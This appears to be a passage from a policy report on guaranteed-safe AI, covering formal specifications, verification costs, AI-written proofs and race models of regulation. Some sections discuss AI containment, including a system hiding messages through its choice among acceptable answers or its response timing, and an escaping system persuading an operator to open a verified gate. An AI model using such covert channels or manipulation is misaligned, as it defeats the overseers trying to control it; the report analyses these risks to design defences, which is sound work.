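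It also gives officials a reason to read the specification closely, even when a computer has checked the proof. *Containment Verification* (2026) reports a flaw of this kind in its own method for containing AI agents. A specification can pass the verifier and three further checks while the running system goes unmonitored, because some of the specification's safety conditions are empty. For the tank, an equivalent rule would be that the heater must switch off whenever the thermometer reads above 200 degrees. If the thermometer only goes up to 100, every controller obeys the rule, so the certificate would be correct but would not show that the heater ever switches off.

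### Harm in open settings

For many products, nobody knows how to write the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's developer could require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, rather than define harmful advice. But the developer would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

A simpler substitute for defining harm, such as a ban on naming certain chemicals, may track harm fairly well until a capable system starts working around it. A chatbot trained to satisfy its users could learn to describe a banned chemical without naming it. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

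Sound overapproximation offers little help here. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. This could work for a self-driving car, which can assume that a pedestrian may move in any direction at up to running speed and keep far enough away. But the reader of a chatbot's answer might do almost anything afterwards. A world model that allowed for all of it would include, for every possible answer, a reader who goes on to do harm. The gatekeeper would therefore have to block every answer, even a soup recipe.

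Ammann concedes most of this. She does not think guaranteed safe AI is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She also thinks it fits poorly where chaotic dynamics dominate or where outcomes depend on what particular individuals do. She expects it to work better for electrical grids, supply chains, research and development processes, and software.

A grid is suitable because engineers understand the physics of power lines, the safety limits are mostly numbers such as the maximum current in each line, and the choices of millions of households average out. Engineers can also often specify safety for a whole system when they can't do so for its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that it is possible to state that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has formally defined what it means for a camera to recognise one correctly.

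An AI system that plans for a grid could still influence people in ways the specification leaves out. If about a thousand schedules were all acceptable, a system with aims of its own might use its choice among them to pass on a hidden message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. Where that is too strict, engineers can limit the number of acceptable answers. A single choice among 1,024 answers carries at most ten bits. These limits do not fully close the channel, because the system could also vary how long it takes to reply, as a commenter on her essay noted.

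In his comment, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when arguing that guarantees are feasible, but to the urgent need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing that they are important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work the approach could cover. The complaint about domains counts against a guarantee requirement because the requirement would bind frontier developers, whose main products are general systems that converse in natural language.

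Ammann offers two reasons why the suitable domains still matter for severe risks. She wants to contain AI systems that are too dangerous for people to deal with directly, while still getting useful answers from them. She also thinks that verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage that hostile people or AI systems could do. But a government could get much of this second benefit without a rule for frontier developers, by setting standards for grid operators and software suppliers.

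### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson asks how anyone with a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine could tell that the machine in the laboratory is the one in the proof. The laboratory's machine might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and an inspector might have to take it apart to find out. Someone using a chatbot on the internet has no direct way to tell which program is running. Dickson concludes that guarantees would need intensive, continuous physical inspection, which he doubts AI companies would accept.

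Ammann's answer is to tie the certificate to the system with cryptography. One way to do this would be as follows.

1. The developer computes a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and the certificate includes it.
2. When the program starts, a security chip in the computer computes the fingerprint of what is actually loaded.
3. The chip signs the result with a secret key that never leaves it.
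4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the two fingerprints.

Swapping the program for another would then produce a mismatch. The regulator would still have to trust the chip and its manufacturer, and Ammann accepts that real confidence requires untampered hardware. Attackers have already broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, according to Dalrymple and colleagues. Like Tegmark and Omohundro, they would build up from simple components that have their own proofs, including sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them.

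A proof may also not cover the program that actually runs. *Containment Verification* proves its safety theorem for a simplified mathematical version of the software, not for the Python code. That version leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and what happens when several processes run at once. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis lists matching proofs to systems among the problems that still need work. Dickson's objection therefore holds for now, but engineers could plausibly overcome it. Governments already combine seals, records and inspections to track other dangerous equipment, and they could track verified machines the same way while the cryptographic methods mature.

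### A theorem about safe general intelligence

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent all at once. Whether the result rules out safety guarantees depends on how they define those terms.

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It must answer correctly or decline to answer.
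- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an artificial general intelligence if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The proof adapts arguments by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. For any AI system A that judges whether computer programs eventually stop, it is possible to write a program G that queries A about whether G itself stops. G then runs for ever if A answers that it stops, and stops at once if A gives any other answer or declines to answer.

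If A said that G stops, G would run for ever and A would have made a false claim. A safe system never does that, so A does not say that G stops, and therefore G stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer without being wrong. So there is a problem that a human can provably solve and A cannot. (This short version assumes that A always finishes and behaves predictably, but the full proof does not.)

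Retraining A to handle G would not help, because there would be another program that the new system could not handle. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to certain planning and search problems. They also prove a version for systems that state probabilities, which count as safe if each stated probability is within 0.25 of the true one. Any safe system of this kind that always finishes must decline to answer for some program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99.

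This does not show that safe and powerful AI is impossible. The theorem is about false claims, not harm, and a gatekeeper that keeps water below 80 degrees makes no claims about arbitrary programs. The definition of general intelligence is also very demanding, since one contrived failure disqualifies a system that outperforms people at everything else. Panigrahy and Sharan note that such a system could solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that practical uses could rely on looser definitions. Their result therefore does not indicate how large the capability lag would be.

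The theorem implies that a verifier that never certifies a bad program must sometimes fail to certify a good one, so a rule that requires certificates will exclude some safe systems. Developers can often avoid this by writing programs with the proof in mind, because they only have to verify the programs they write.

People have read too much into such results before. An earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can ensure a sufficiently complex AI system never acts unsafely. Many press accounts took this to rule out safe designs altogether. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, pointed out that this conclusion would also count against formal verification, a well-established field.

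### Dangers a guarantee could address now

Developers could write useful guarantees today for dangers that can be defined by a precise rule about a digital system or a simple machine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in certain places, stop after a set time or have a remote off switch.

In her programme thesis, Ammann recounts how a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, built verified components that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. In ARIA's 2025 interview, Dalrymple named a verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration. It would protect the connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which used to run on dedicated wires and now use the internet.

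| Danger | What a proof could establish with present knowledge | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders exploit bugs in critical software | The program has no flaws of a specified kind | Stolen passwords, faulty hardware, flaws outside the specification |
| A customer orders the DNA of a known pathogen | The machine cannot make any sequence on a list | Pathogens missing from the list, other machines |
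| An AI agent overspends or deletes files | Every action passes through a gate that forbids this | Harm done through permitted actions |
| A chatbot helps someone design a new pathogen | Nothing that covers the danger | The whole danger |
| An AI system manipulates the people it talks to | Only a limit on how much it can communicate | Manipulation within the limit |

The guarantees would only partly cover an AI system that tries to escape human control. If the system can act only through a verified gate, a proof can rule out particular steps, such as copying itself to another computer over the network. But *Containment Verification* explicitly excludes deception and manipulation from its guarantee, and a system that talks to its operators might persuade one of them to open the gate.

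For biological weapons, the proof that someone could write today would cover the synthesis machine, not the chatbot. A government could require that proof from the machine's manufacturer even if the chatbot's developer could prove nothing. If the government also required a proof from the chatbot's developer, the developer would have to replace open conversation with something narrower, such as requests in a fixed format and answers that a gatekeeper can check.

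## How far verifiable designs lag, and whether the gap is closing

A developer can make an AI system verifiable in two ways, which have very different effects on capability. It can constrain the neural network so that people or programs can analyse how it works. Or it can leave the network alone and check its outputs, as the gatekeeper on the water tank does.

Constraining the network tends to make it worse at everything, including harmless tasks. If the developer leaves the network unconstrained and checks its outputs instead, it must write a specification and a world model, run the check, and lose the useful outputs that the check rejects.

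### Turning a cost into a delay

The capability lag is easiest to estimate when a verifiable design can match an ordinary system but needs more computing power to do so. Researchers describe the resources behind a frontier model as its effective compute, which combines the computing used in training with improvements in method that produce more capability from the same computing.

Suppose that the frontier's effective compute grows g times a year, and that a verifiable design needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one for equal capability. If both have the same resources, the verifiable design performs like an ordinary model with 1/k of the frontier's effective compute. It therefore matches the frontier as it stood L years ago, where gᴸ = k. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

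L = ln k / ln g

If g is 10, a design that needs 100 times the compute is two years behind, and one that needs 1,000 times as much is three years behind. A safeguard that adds 1% to the compute needed (k = 1.01) causes a lag of about 38 hours.

Ten is a cautious round value for g. Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. Multiplying these gives a g of about 15, though the estimate for methods is so uncertain that g could be anywhere from 9 to 26. At 15, the lags for k = 100 and k = 1,000 shrink to about 20 and 31 months. These estimates predate the rapid progress of 2026, so g may be higher now. A higher g shortens the lag in years but doesn't bring the verifiable design any closer to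 the frontier in capability, because the frontier advances further each year.

The formula holds only if the verifiable project is as well funded as its rivals. Having a tenth of their resources has the same effect as multiplying k by ten, which adds a year to the lag at g = 10. The formula also depends on every improvement in ordinary AI carrying over to the verifiable design. If the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the verifiable design's grows only fivefold, the lag gets about five months longer with each year of frontier progress. Some designs would never catch up, however much computing they had, and the formula doesn't apply to them.

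### Networks that people can analyse

Researchers at OpenAI have measured how much extra compute one kind of constrained network needs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and each one sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and the researchers could trace what it did.

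They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One was to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining network was about 16 times smaller than what remained of ordinary models of similar overall quality. The part that handled quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark, another detected its type, and a later part of the network copied the type to the end of the text.

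This kind of understanding can reveal failures that a tester might not think to look for. In another task, the model had to close a list with one or two brackets, depending on whether the list was nested inside another. The researchers found that it calculated the nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

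The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and to run as ordinary models of comparable capability. At g = 10, that is a lag of two to three years.

The real lag is much longer, because nobody has built a large model this way. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such networks are unlikely ever to be nearly as efficient as ordinary ones, and that training an interpretable frontier model by this method is infeasible. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so even this goal was five years behind the frontier when they set it.

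Accepting the penalty also doesn't provide a guarantee. The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and their explanations cover how the model usually behaves on a narrow task, whereas a proof would have to cover every input. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. But the models were still small, and one of the ordinary models used for comparison, Pythia-70m, has only about 70 million parameters.

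Proofs about whole networks have dealt with even simpler systems or with very simple properties. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny single-layer transformers trained only to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, and a computer can prove the model's accuracy by running them all. That is impossible for a larger model, so the researchers looked for much shorter proofs that used an understanding of how the model worked. They found some, but the shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds. Small errors that the researchers' explanations did not account for added up, and a larger network would have many more of them.

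Verification programs can handle bigger networks if the property is simple enough. Recent benchmarks in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition have included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million parameters. The property usually checked for an image classifier is that its label for a given picture stays the same if the pixels change by no more than a set amount. A proof of this covers only that picture and changes within that limit, and it does not show that the label is correct.

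One obstacle is size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as VGG-16. Another is that nobody can define harmful advice as precisely as a small change to a picture, so more computing power would not turn a proof about picture labels into a proof about advice. The lag formula therefore has no value of k for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice.

### Free networks with checked outputs

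The compute penalty can be far smaller when developers check outputs instead. Suppose a system proposes an answer, a gatekeeper checks it, and the system tries again if the answer fails. If each attempt has a chance p of passing, the system needs 1/p attempts on average. The check itself usually adds little compute, so k is about 1/p. At g = 10, the lag is about 110 days if half of the attempts pass (k ≈ 2) and a year if a tenth pass (k ≈ 10).

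But retrying does not help when no answer to a task can pass. Ammann's DNA screen, for example, would reject some harmless gene therapies every time. A system behind that screen could match frontier systems at designing enzymes but be unable to supply those therapies, and a single average of its capability would hide both facts.

People have the most experience with checked outputs in software. An AI system that writes verified software must produce a proof as well as a program. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives figures for seL4, a verified operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. If an AI system wrote proof and code in the same ratio, and every line took the same amount of computing, k would be 24 and the lag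 would be about 17 months.

That figure makes verified software look worse than it is. The developer has to prove each version of the program only once, not each time someone uses it, and the program can run as fast as it would have without a proof. In some cases users lose nothing. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the code behind Signal, a widely used encrypted messaging protocol, without changing the code.

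### What ordinary safeguards cost

Most safeguards that developers use today come without guarantees and are cheap by comparison. In early 2025 Anthropic described a set of classifiers, smaller AI models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous requests. The classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the chatbot. In January 2026 the company described a newer version that added about 1%.

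| Method | Computing needed, compared with doing without it | Lag if g = 10 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse network | 100 to 1,000 times | 2 to 3 years | Partial understanding of small models |
| Checked outputs, half of which pass | About 2 times | About 110 days | A guarantee, where a specification exists |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers | 1.24 times | About 34 days | Fewer successful attacks, with no proven limit |
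| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers | 1.01 times | About 38 hours | Fewer successful attacks, with no proven limit |

The lags in the table are rough estimates, because some of these methods make training more expensive while others only make the finished system more expensive to run, and a developer can't always trade one for the other. But the lags differ too much for this to change their order.

Some safeguards reduce a model's capability instead of requiring more computing power. The Chinese lab Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the safer version kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The removal mainly weakened an ability that Moonshot wanted to limit, although it also affects people who test their own computer networks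 for vulnerabilities. A constrained neural network, by contrast, would be less capable at everything from hacking to translation.

A company could adopt low-overhead classifiers and fall less than two days behind, but it still could not tell a regulator how likely its chatbot was to help with a mass-casualty attack. It is therefore misleading to cite these classifiers as evidence that a guarantee requirement would set developers back only slightly. The penalty for using sparse networks is also poor evidence that every guarantee would set developers back a lot, because a developer who checks outputs doesn't need a sparse network.

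### When guarantees pay for themselves

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to become cheaper with use, because one specification and verification method can serve many models. Whether guarantees become cheaper than testing depends on how many models share the specification and method.

A developer that provides guarantees pays a one-off cost F to write the specification, build the world model and develop the verifier, then v to verify each model. Testing each model without a guarantee costs e. Over n models, guarantees cost F + nv and testing costs ne, so if v is less than e, guarantees become cheaper after F/(e − v) models.

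Suppose the one-off cost is $200 million, verifying a model costs $2 million, and testing one costs $12 million. A company that verifies instead of testing saves $10 million on each model, so it breaks even after 20 models. If it releases four a year, that takes five years. If five such companies share the one-off cost, each breaks even after four models, or one year. This is a reason for governments or industry groups to pay for specifications, since a single company would take much longer to recover the cost.

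The calculation depends heavily on the specification staying useful. A specification for a chatbot that only writes text would not cover a later model that can also send emails and make payments. If the company has to start again after every ten models, the cost per model is $20 million of the initial cost plus $2 million for verification, or $22 million in total. It would then be cheaper to keep testing for $12 million.

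Guarantees may also replace only some of the tests. A company with a proof that its model cannot send customer records to outsiders would still want to test whether the model gives dangerous medical advice. If it can drop only half of its testing, it saves $6 million per model on tests, spends $2 million on verification, and needs 50 models to break even. Testing could also get cheaper. If AI agents did most of the work and testing cost only $4 million per model, a company that could drop all of it would need 100 models.

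These figures don't include lost sales. If the verifiable design is less capable and brings in $10 million less per model, the saving disappears and the company never breaks even, however many models it makes.

Gatekeepers are much easier to reuse than proofs about a network's inner workings. A company can put a new network behind the same gatekeeper without proving anything about the network, so v may be close to zero. A proof about one network's weights does not carry over to the next, because training produces different weights, and the company may have to repeat most of the work.

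### AI systems that write proofs

Proving things about software has become much cheaper because AI systems can now write the proofs. The seL4 kernel took 20 person-years to verify, which helps explain why so few companies have verified any software. In December 2025, Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* that AI would soon make verification much cheaper. Language models sometimes make things up, but this does little harm in a proof because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again.

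Within a year there was strong evidence that he was right. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working since 2024 to put it into a form a computer could check. Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and produced 13 million lines in the proof language Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

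The estimated price was low for work on that scale. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician leading the human effort, had received £1 million to fund it for five years. Claude's run produced about six billion tokens, the small units of text that AI companies charge for. Those tokens would cost $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model, but Anthropic used an internal model and its real costs are unknown.

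This comes to a little over two cents per line of finished proof. At that rate, a proof as long as seL4's, at 200,000 lines, would cost less than $5,000. The comparison is very loose, because AI systems write much longer proofs than people do and proofs about software differ from proofs about numbers. But even if an AI system needed a hundred times as many lines, the proof would cost under half a million dollars, well below the salaries for 20 person-years of expert work.

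In October, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, applied the same approach to everyday software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. The researchers included Gross and Agrawal, who had worked on the proofs about tiny transformers.

The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many random inputs to see whether any make it crash. Claude instead proved that no input up to a set size could crash the program.

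1. The researchers took the test programs that already existed for a library and stated the expected result as a mathematical property. The compiled program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.
2. Claude tried to write a proof that this holds for every input smaller than 64 megabytes.
3. If Claude found a real bug on the way, it could repair the code and prove the property of the repaired version.
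4. A small trusted program, the kernel of the proof system Rocq, checked the finished proof.

Claude's no-crash proofs covered 239 test programs and took a few weeks, according to *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total length of the proofs at a billion lines of Rocq. That is 5,000 times the length of the seL4 proof. Nobody will ever read it all, but people who trust the proof checker don't have to.

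The few weeks spent on 123 libraries can't quite be compared with the 20 person-years spent on one small kernel, because the seL4 proof establishes much more. It shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the library proofs show only that the test programs do not crash. A photo display library could pass even if it showed every photograph upside down. The library proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time and runs on a RISC-V processor with a simplified version of Linux. Anthropic published the specifications of some targets that Claude could not prove.

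Google's work on Signal, published in November, went further. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean to prove several properties of the protocol's reference software. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. Another is that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved these properties of the machine code, the instructions the processor carries out, so their proof does not rely on the program that translates human-written code into those instructions.

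The method resembles guaranteed safe AI on a small scale. The agents that search for proofs are untrusted, and a gatekeeper accepts their work only if Lean's kernel verifies it against a specification that people have approved. The company can therefore start using better agents immediately without weakening the guarantee.

Frontier progress helps close the gap for verified software, because the most capable model is also the best at writing proofs. A company can have a powerful opaque model write the code and the proof together, so it no longer has to choose between that model's unverified code and a weaker model that it understands. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that systems with guarantees can be competitive, and they already have good evidence of this for verified software.

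### The cost of saying what to prove

Most of the harms people fear from frontier AI are harder to specify than a crash. If Dickson is right that the main difficulty is modelling the world and defining harm, making proofs easier to produce helps with only the smaller part of the problem.

How much time AI saves by speeding up proofs depends on how much of a project's time goes to them. Suppose a project spends ten months on proofs and two on the world model and specification. If AI reduces the proofs to a day, the project takes about two months instead of twelve. A project that spends two months on proofs and ten on the model and specification would still take about ten.

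The library project moved so quickly partly because it skipped most of this work. Programmers had already written the fuzz tests, and everyone agrees that a program should not crash. The Signal proof required more of it. Its 6.5 million lines rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which people have to trust because the checker cannot verify that they are right. The trusted part is only 0.4% of the whole, but it is three times as long as the seL4 kernel. An expert carefully reviewing 200 lines a day would need 130 working days to finish. Cryptographers had also spent many years working out what a secure messaging protocol should do before any AI agent attempted the proof.

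People in the industry report the same shift. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, asked a Claude model to translate some of the company's software into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but they say it does not show that the software is correct, because a proof covers only the model and specification that the AI system chose. They think specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services and benefits if customers believe they still need experts, but the Signal figures support their view.

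An AI system can also write the specification, which saves time but creates a new risk. Suppose a company asks an AI system to prove that its payment software is safe, and the system writes a specification that covers payments in dollars but omits refunds. The proof would be valid, but the company might not notice the omission until a thief exploited it. Google's researchers addressed this risk by having people guide the agent that wrote their specifications and approve the result. That works for a messaging protocol that experts understand well, but it would be much harder for an official who had to approve thousands of pages about how a chatbot's answers affect its users.

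Modeling physical systems also requires measurements, which AI cannot supply by reasoning alone. Dickson notes that collecting data about a system's starting state is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. In 2024, after several years of work, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the data filled 1.4 million gigabytes. A guarantee that relied on a detailed model of a person would need far more. The kind of cautious model Ammann proposes would need less data, but someone would still have to collect it.

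Dickson also predicted that advances in AI would not help much with such models until it was too late for them to matter. The events of 2026 count against a broad version of this claim, because AI has made proofs about real software easy to produce while there is still time to use them. The narrower claim about biology and human behaviour still stands, since no one has used AI to produce a sound world model of how a new virus affects the body, or of what people do with a chatbot's advice. Until someone does, it is unclear when verifiable designs will catch up for those uses.

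### ARIA's change of course

The British agency ARIA has had to choose which of these problems to work on. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally had three strands and a total budget of £59 million. Mathematicians and computer scientists would build a common language and tools for writing world models and specifications. A separate team would train AI systems to specialise in using those tools. Other teams would test the results in areas such as electricity grids.

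The results from Anthropic and Google suggest that ARIA was right to move its funding for specialised AI models to verification tools in May 2026. The two companies' AI agents, which ARIA did not have to pay for, already write millions of lines of proofs, but tools that help people write and check specifications are still scarce. The programme continues in its new form, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists funding as open. It describes research teams working on formal verification, on how to fit such tools into society, and on category theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe how the parts of a system fit together.

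The programme could make a guarantee requirement easier to meet for grids, supply chains and critical software, where better tools would make specifications quicker to write. It is unlikely to do the same for general chatbots.

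## What competition does to a costly requirement

Requiring safety guarantees would leave the developers of general chatbots with a weaker product, probably for years. The harm to these developers and the gain in safety would both depend on whether their rivals had to meet the same requirement. Researchers have studied this problem with simple mathematical models of a race. The models are too crude to predict what a particular company will do, but they help to show when a rule for one competitor makes everyone safer.

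### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI system.

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
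4. The winner's system works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is equally bad for every team.

Suppose a team with capability 0.9 chooses safety 0.6, and a team with capability 0.7 chooses safety 0.2. Their scores, capability minus safety, are 0.3 and 0.5, so the less capable and less careful team wins. The chance of disaster is then 80%, because it depends only on the winner's safety.

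The number m measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A weak team can easily overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions when m is small, but rarely when m is large.

The teams also care who wins. A team's own safe success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. This ranges from e = 0, where nobody minds who wins, to e = 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

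Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The calculation is short if nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Suppose all n teams have the same safety s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning in place of a rival is worth se to the team, so it gains εse/m. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and the added risk in those cases costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

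s = m/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With m = 1, two bitter rivals (e = 1) choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five bitter rivals, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

The paper has separate formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With m = 2, the three sets of formulas give these chances of disaster:

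| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, but they can reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With the importance of capability at m = 6 and enmity at e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

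The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If they know everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second-strongest team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival therefore takes few precautions, while one that is 1 ahead can be completely safe. If both skill and enmity are low, teams can be less safe when they know only their own capability than when they know everyone's. With two teams and m = e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% in the first case and 67% in the second.

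AI companies publish test scores for each new model, so they know a good deal about one another, and there are many of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of those could compete at the frontier. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them, and directing research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks.

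The teams would all benefit from a binding rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends the model, gives each team's expected payoff as S/n + (1 − e)S(n − 1)/n, where S is the expected safety of the winner. For two bitter rivals (n = 2, e = 1), this is S/2. If they race at m = 1 without knowing anyone's capability, S is 0.5 and each can expect 0.25. A law that forced both to be completely safe would raise S to 1 and each rival's expected payoff to 0.5.

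### A rule that reaches only one team

Every team in the original model chooses its own level of safety, so the results do not cover a law that binds one team but not another. The illustration below is this report's own adaptation of the model to such a law.

Two teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and m. The outsider, which the law does not reach, keeps its safety at b. The regulated team must keep its safety at b + d, where d is the extra safety that the law demands and is no more than m. The regulated team now wins only if its capability exceeds the outsider's by more than d. The probability of this is:

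P = (1 − d/m)²/2

The risk of disaster is 1 − b − dP. The law reduces the original risk, 1 − b, by the extra safety, d, multiplied by the chance, P, that the team providing it wins.

Suppose both teams would keep a safety of 0.2 if there were no law. A full guarantee then requires an extra 0.8.

| Law | m | Regulated team wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | 0.80 |
| Moderate (d = 1/3), one team | 1 | 22% | 0.73 |
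| Full guarantee (d = 0.8), one team | 1 | 2% | 0.78 |
| Full guarantee (d = 0.8), one team | 3 | 27% | 0.58 |
| Moderate (d = 1/3), both teams | 1 | Not applicable | 0.47 |
| Full guarantee (d = 0.8), both teams | 1 | Not applicable | 0 |

At m = 1, the strict one-sided law barely reduces the risk because the team that obeys it almost never wins. The moderate law requires less than half as much extra safety but reduces the risk by more than four times as much. The best one-sided law sets d at m/3. If skill matters enough that m/3 reaches the extra safety needed for a full guarantee, the strictest law becomes the best one. With a starting safety of 0.2, this happens once m reaches 2.4. A moderate law for both teams reduces the risk far more than requiring a full guarantee from only one.

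Even the strict one-sided law reduces the risk slightly, which counts against the claim that such a law burdens developers without adding any safety. But this result depends on the two teams being equally careless without the law. If the regulated team would have kept a safety of 0.5 voluntarily and the outsider 0.2, the risk at m = 1 is about 0.73 without a law. Requiring a full guarantee from the regulated team raises the risk to 0.78, because that team then rarely wins. A strict one-sided rule is therefore most worrying when the companies a government can regulate are already the more careful ones.

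The illustration assumes that the outsider never changes its behaviour. In the original model, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions, so an outsider might become safer once the law had slowed its rival. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. But they were playing a game, and a company that is ahead may have investors who want it to extend its lead.

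The illustration leaves out the possibility that the regulated team's engineers and customers might also move to the outsider, making it more capable. It also leaves out customers who would pay extra for a certificate. It assumes that a disaster is equally bad wherever it starts, and it includes only one race, so it cannot show whether a law would encourage research that helps in the next one.

### When safety gets cheaper

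In both versions of the model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Research can change that ratio. If each unit of safety reduces capability by only k units, the regulated team wins with probability (1 − kd/m)²/2. At m = 1, halving k from 1 reduces the risk under the one-sided full guarantee from 0.78 to 0.66. Cutting k to a third reduces it to 0.58, the same as tripling m. Proofs that sacrifice less capability could therefore reduce the risk under a one-sided rule as much as a change in the nature of the race, at least for systems with a usable specification.

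Other kinds of safety research may achieve less than they seem to. Suppose researchers discover a technique that adds 0.2 to every system's safety without slowing anyone down. Two bitter rivals at m = 1, who had settled at a safety of 0.5, would still have a total safety of 0.5 in equilibrium, because each would reduce its own precautions from 0.5 to 0.3 to go faster. A legal minimum on total safety would prevent this, which is a good reason to set one even while safety research is going well.

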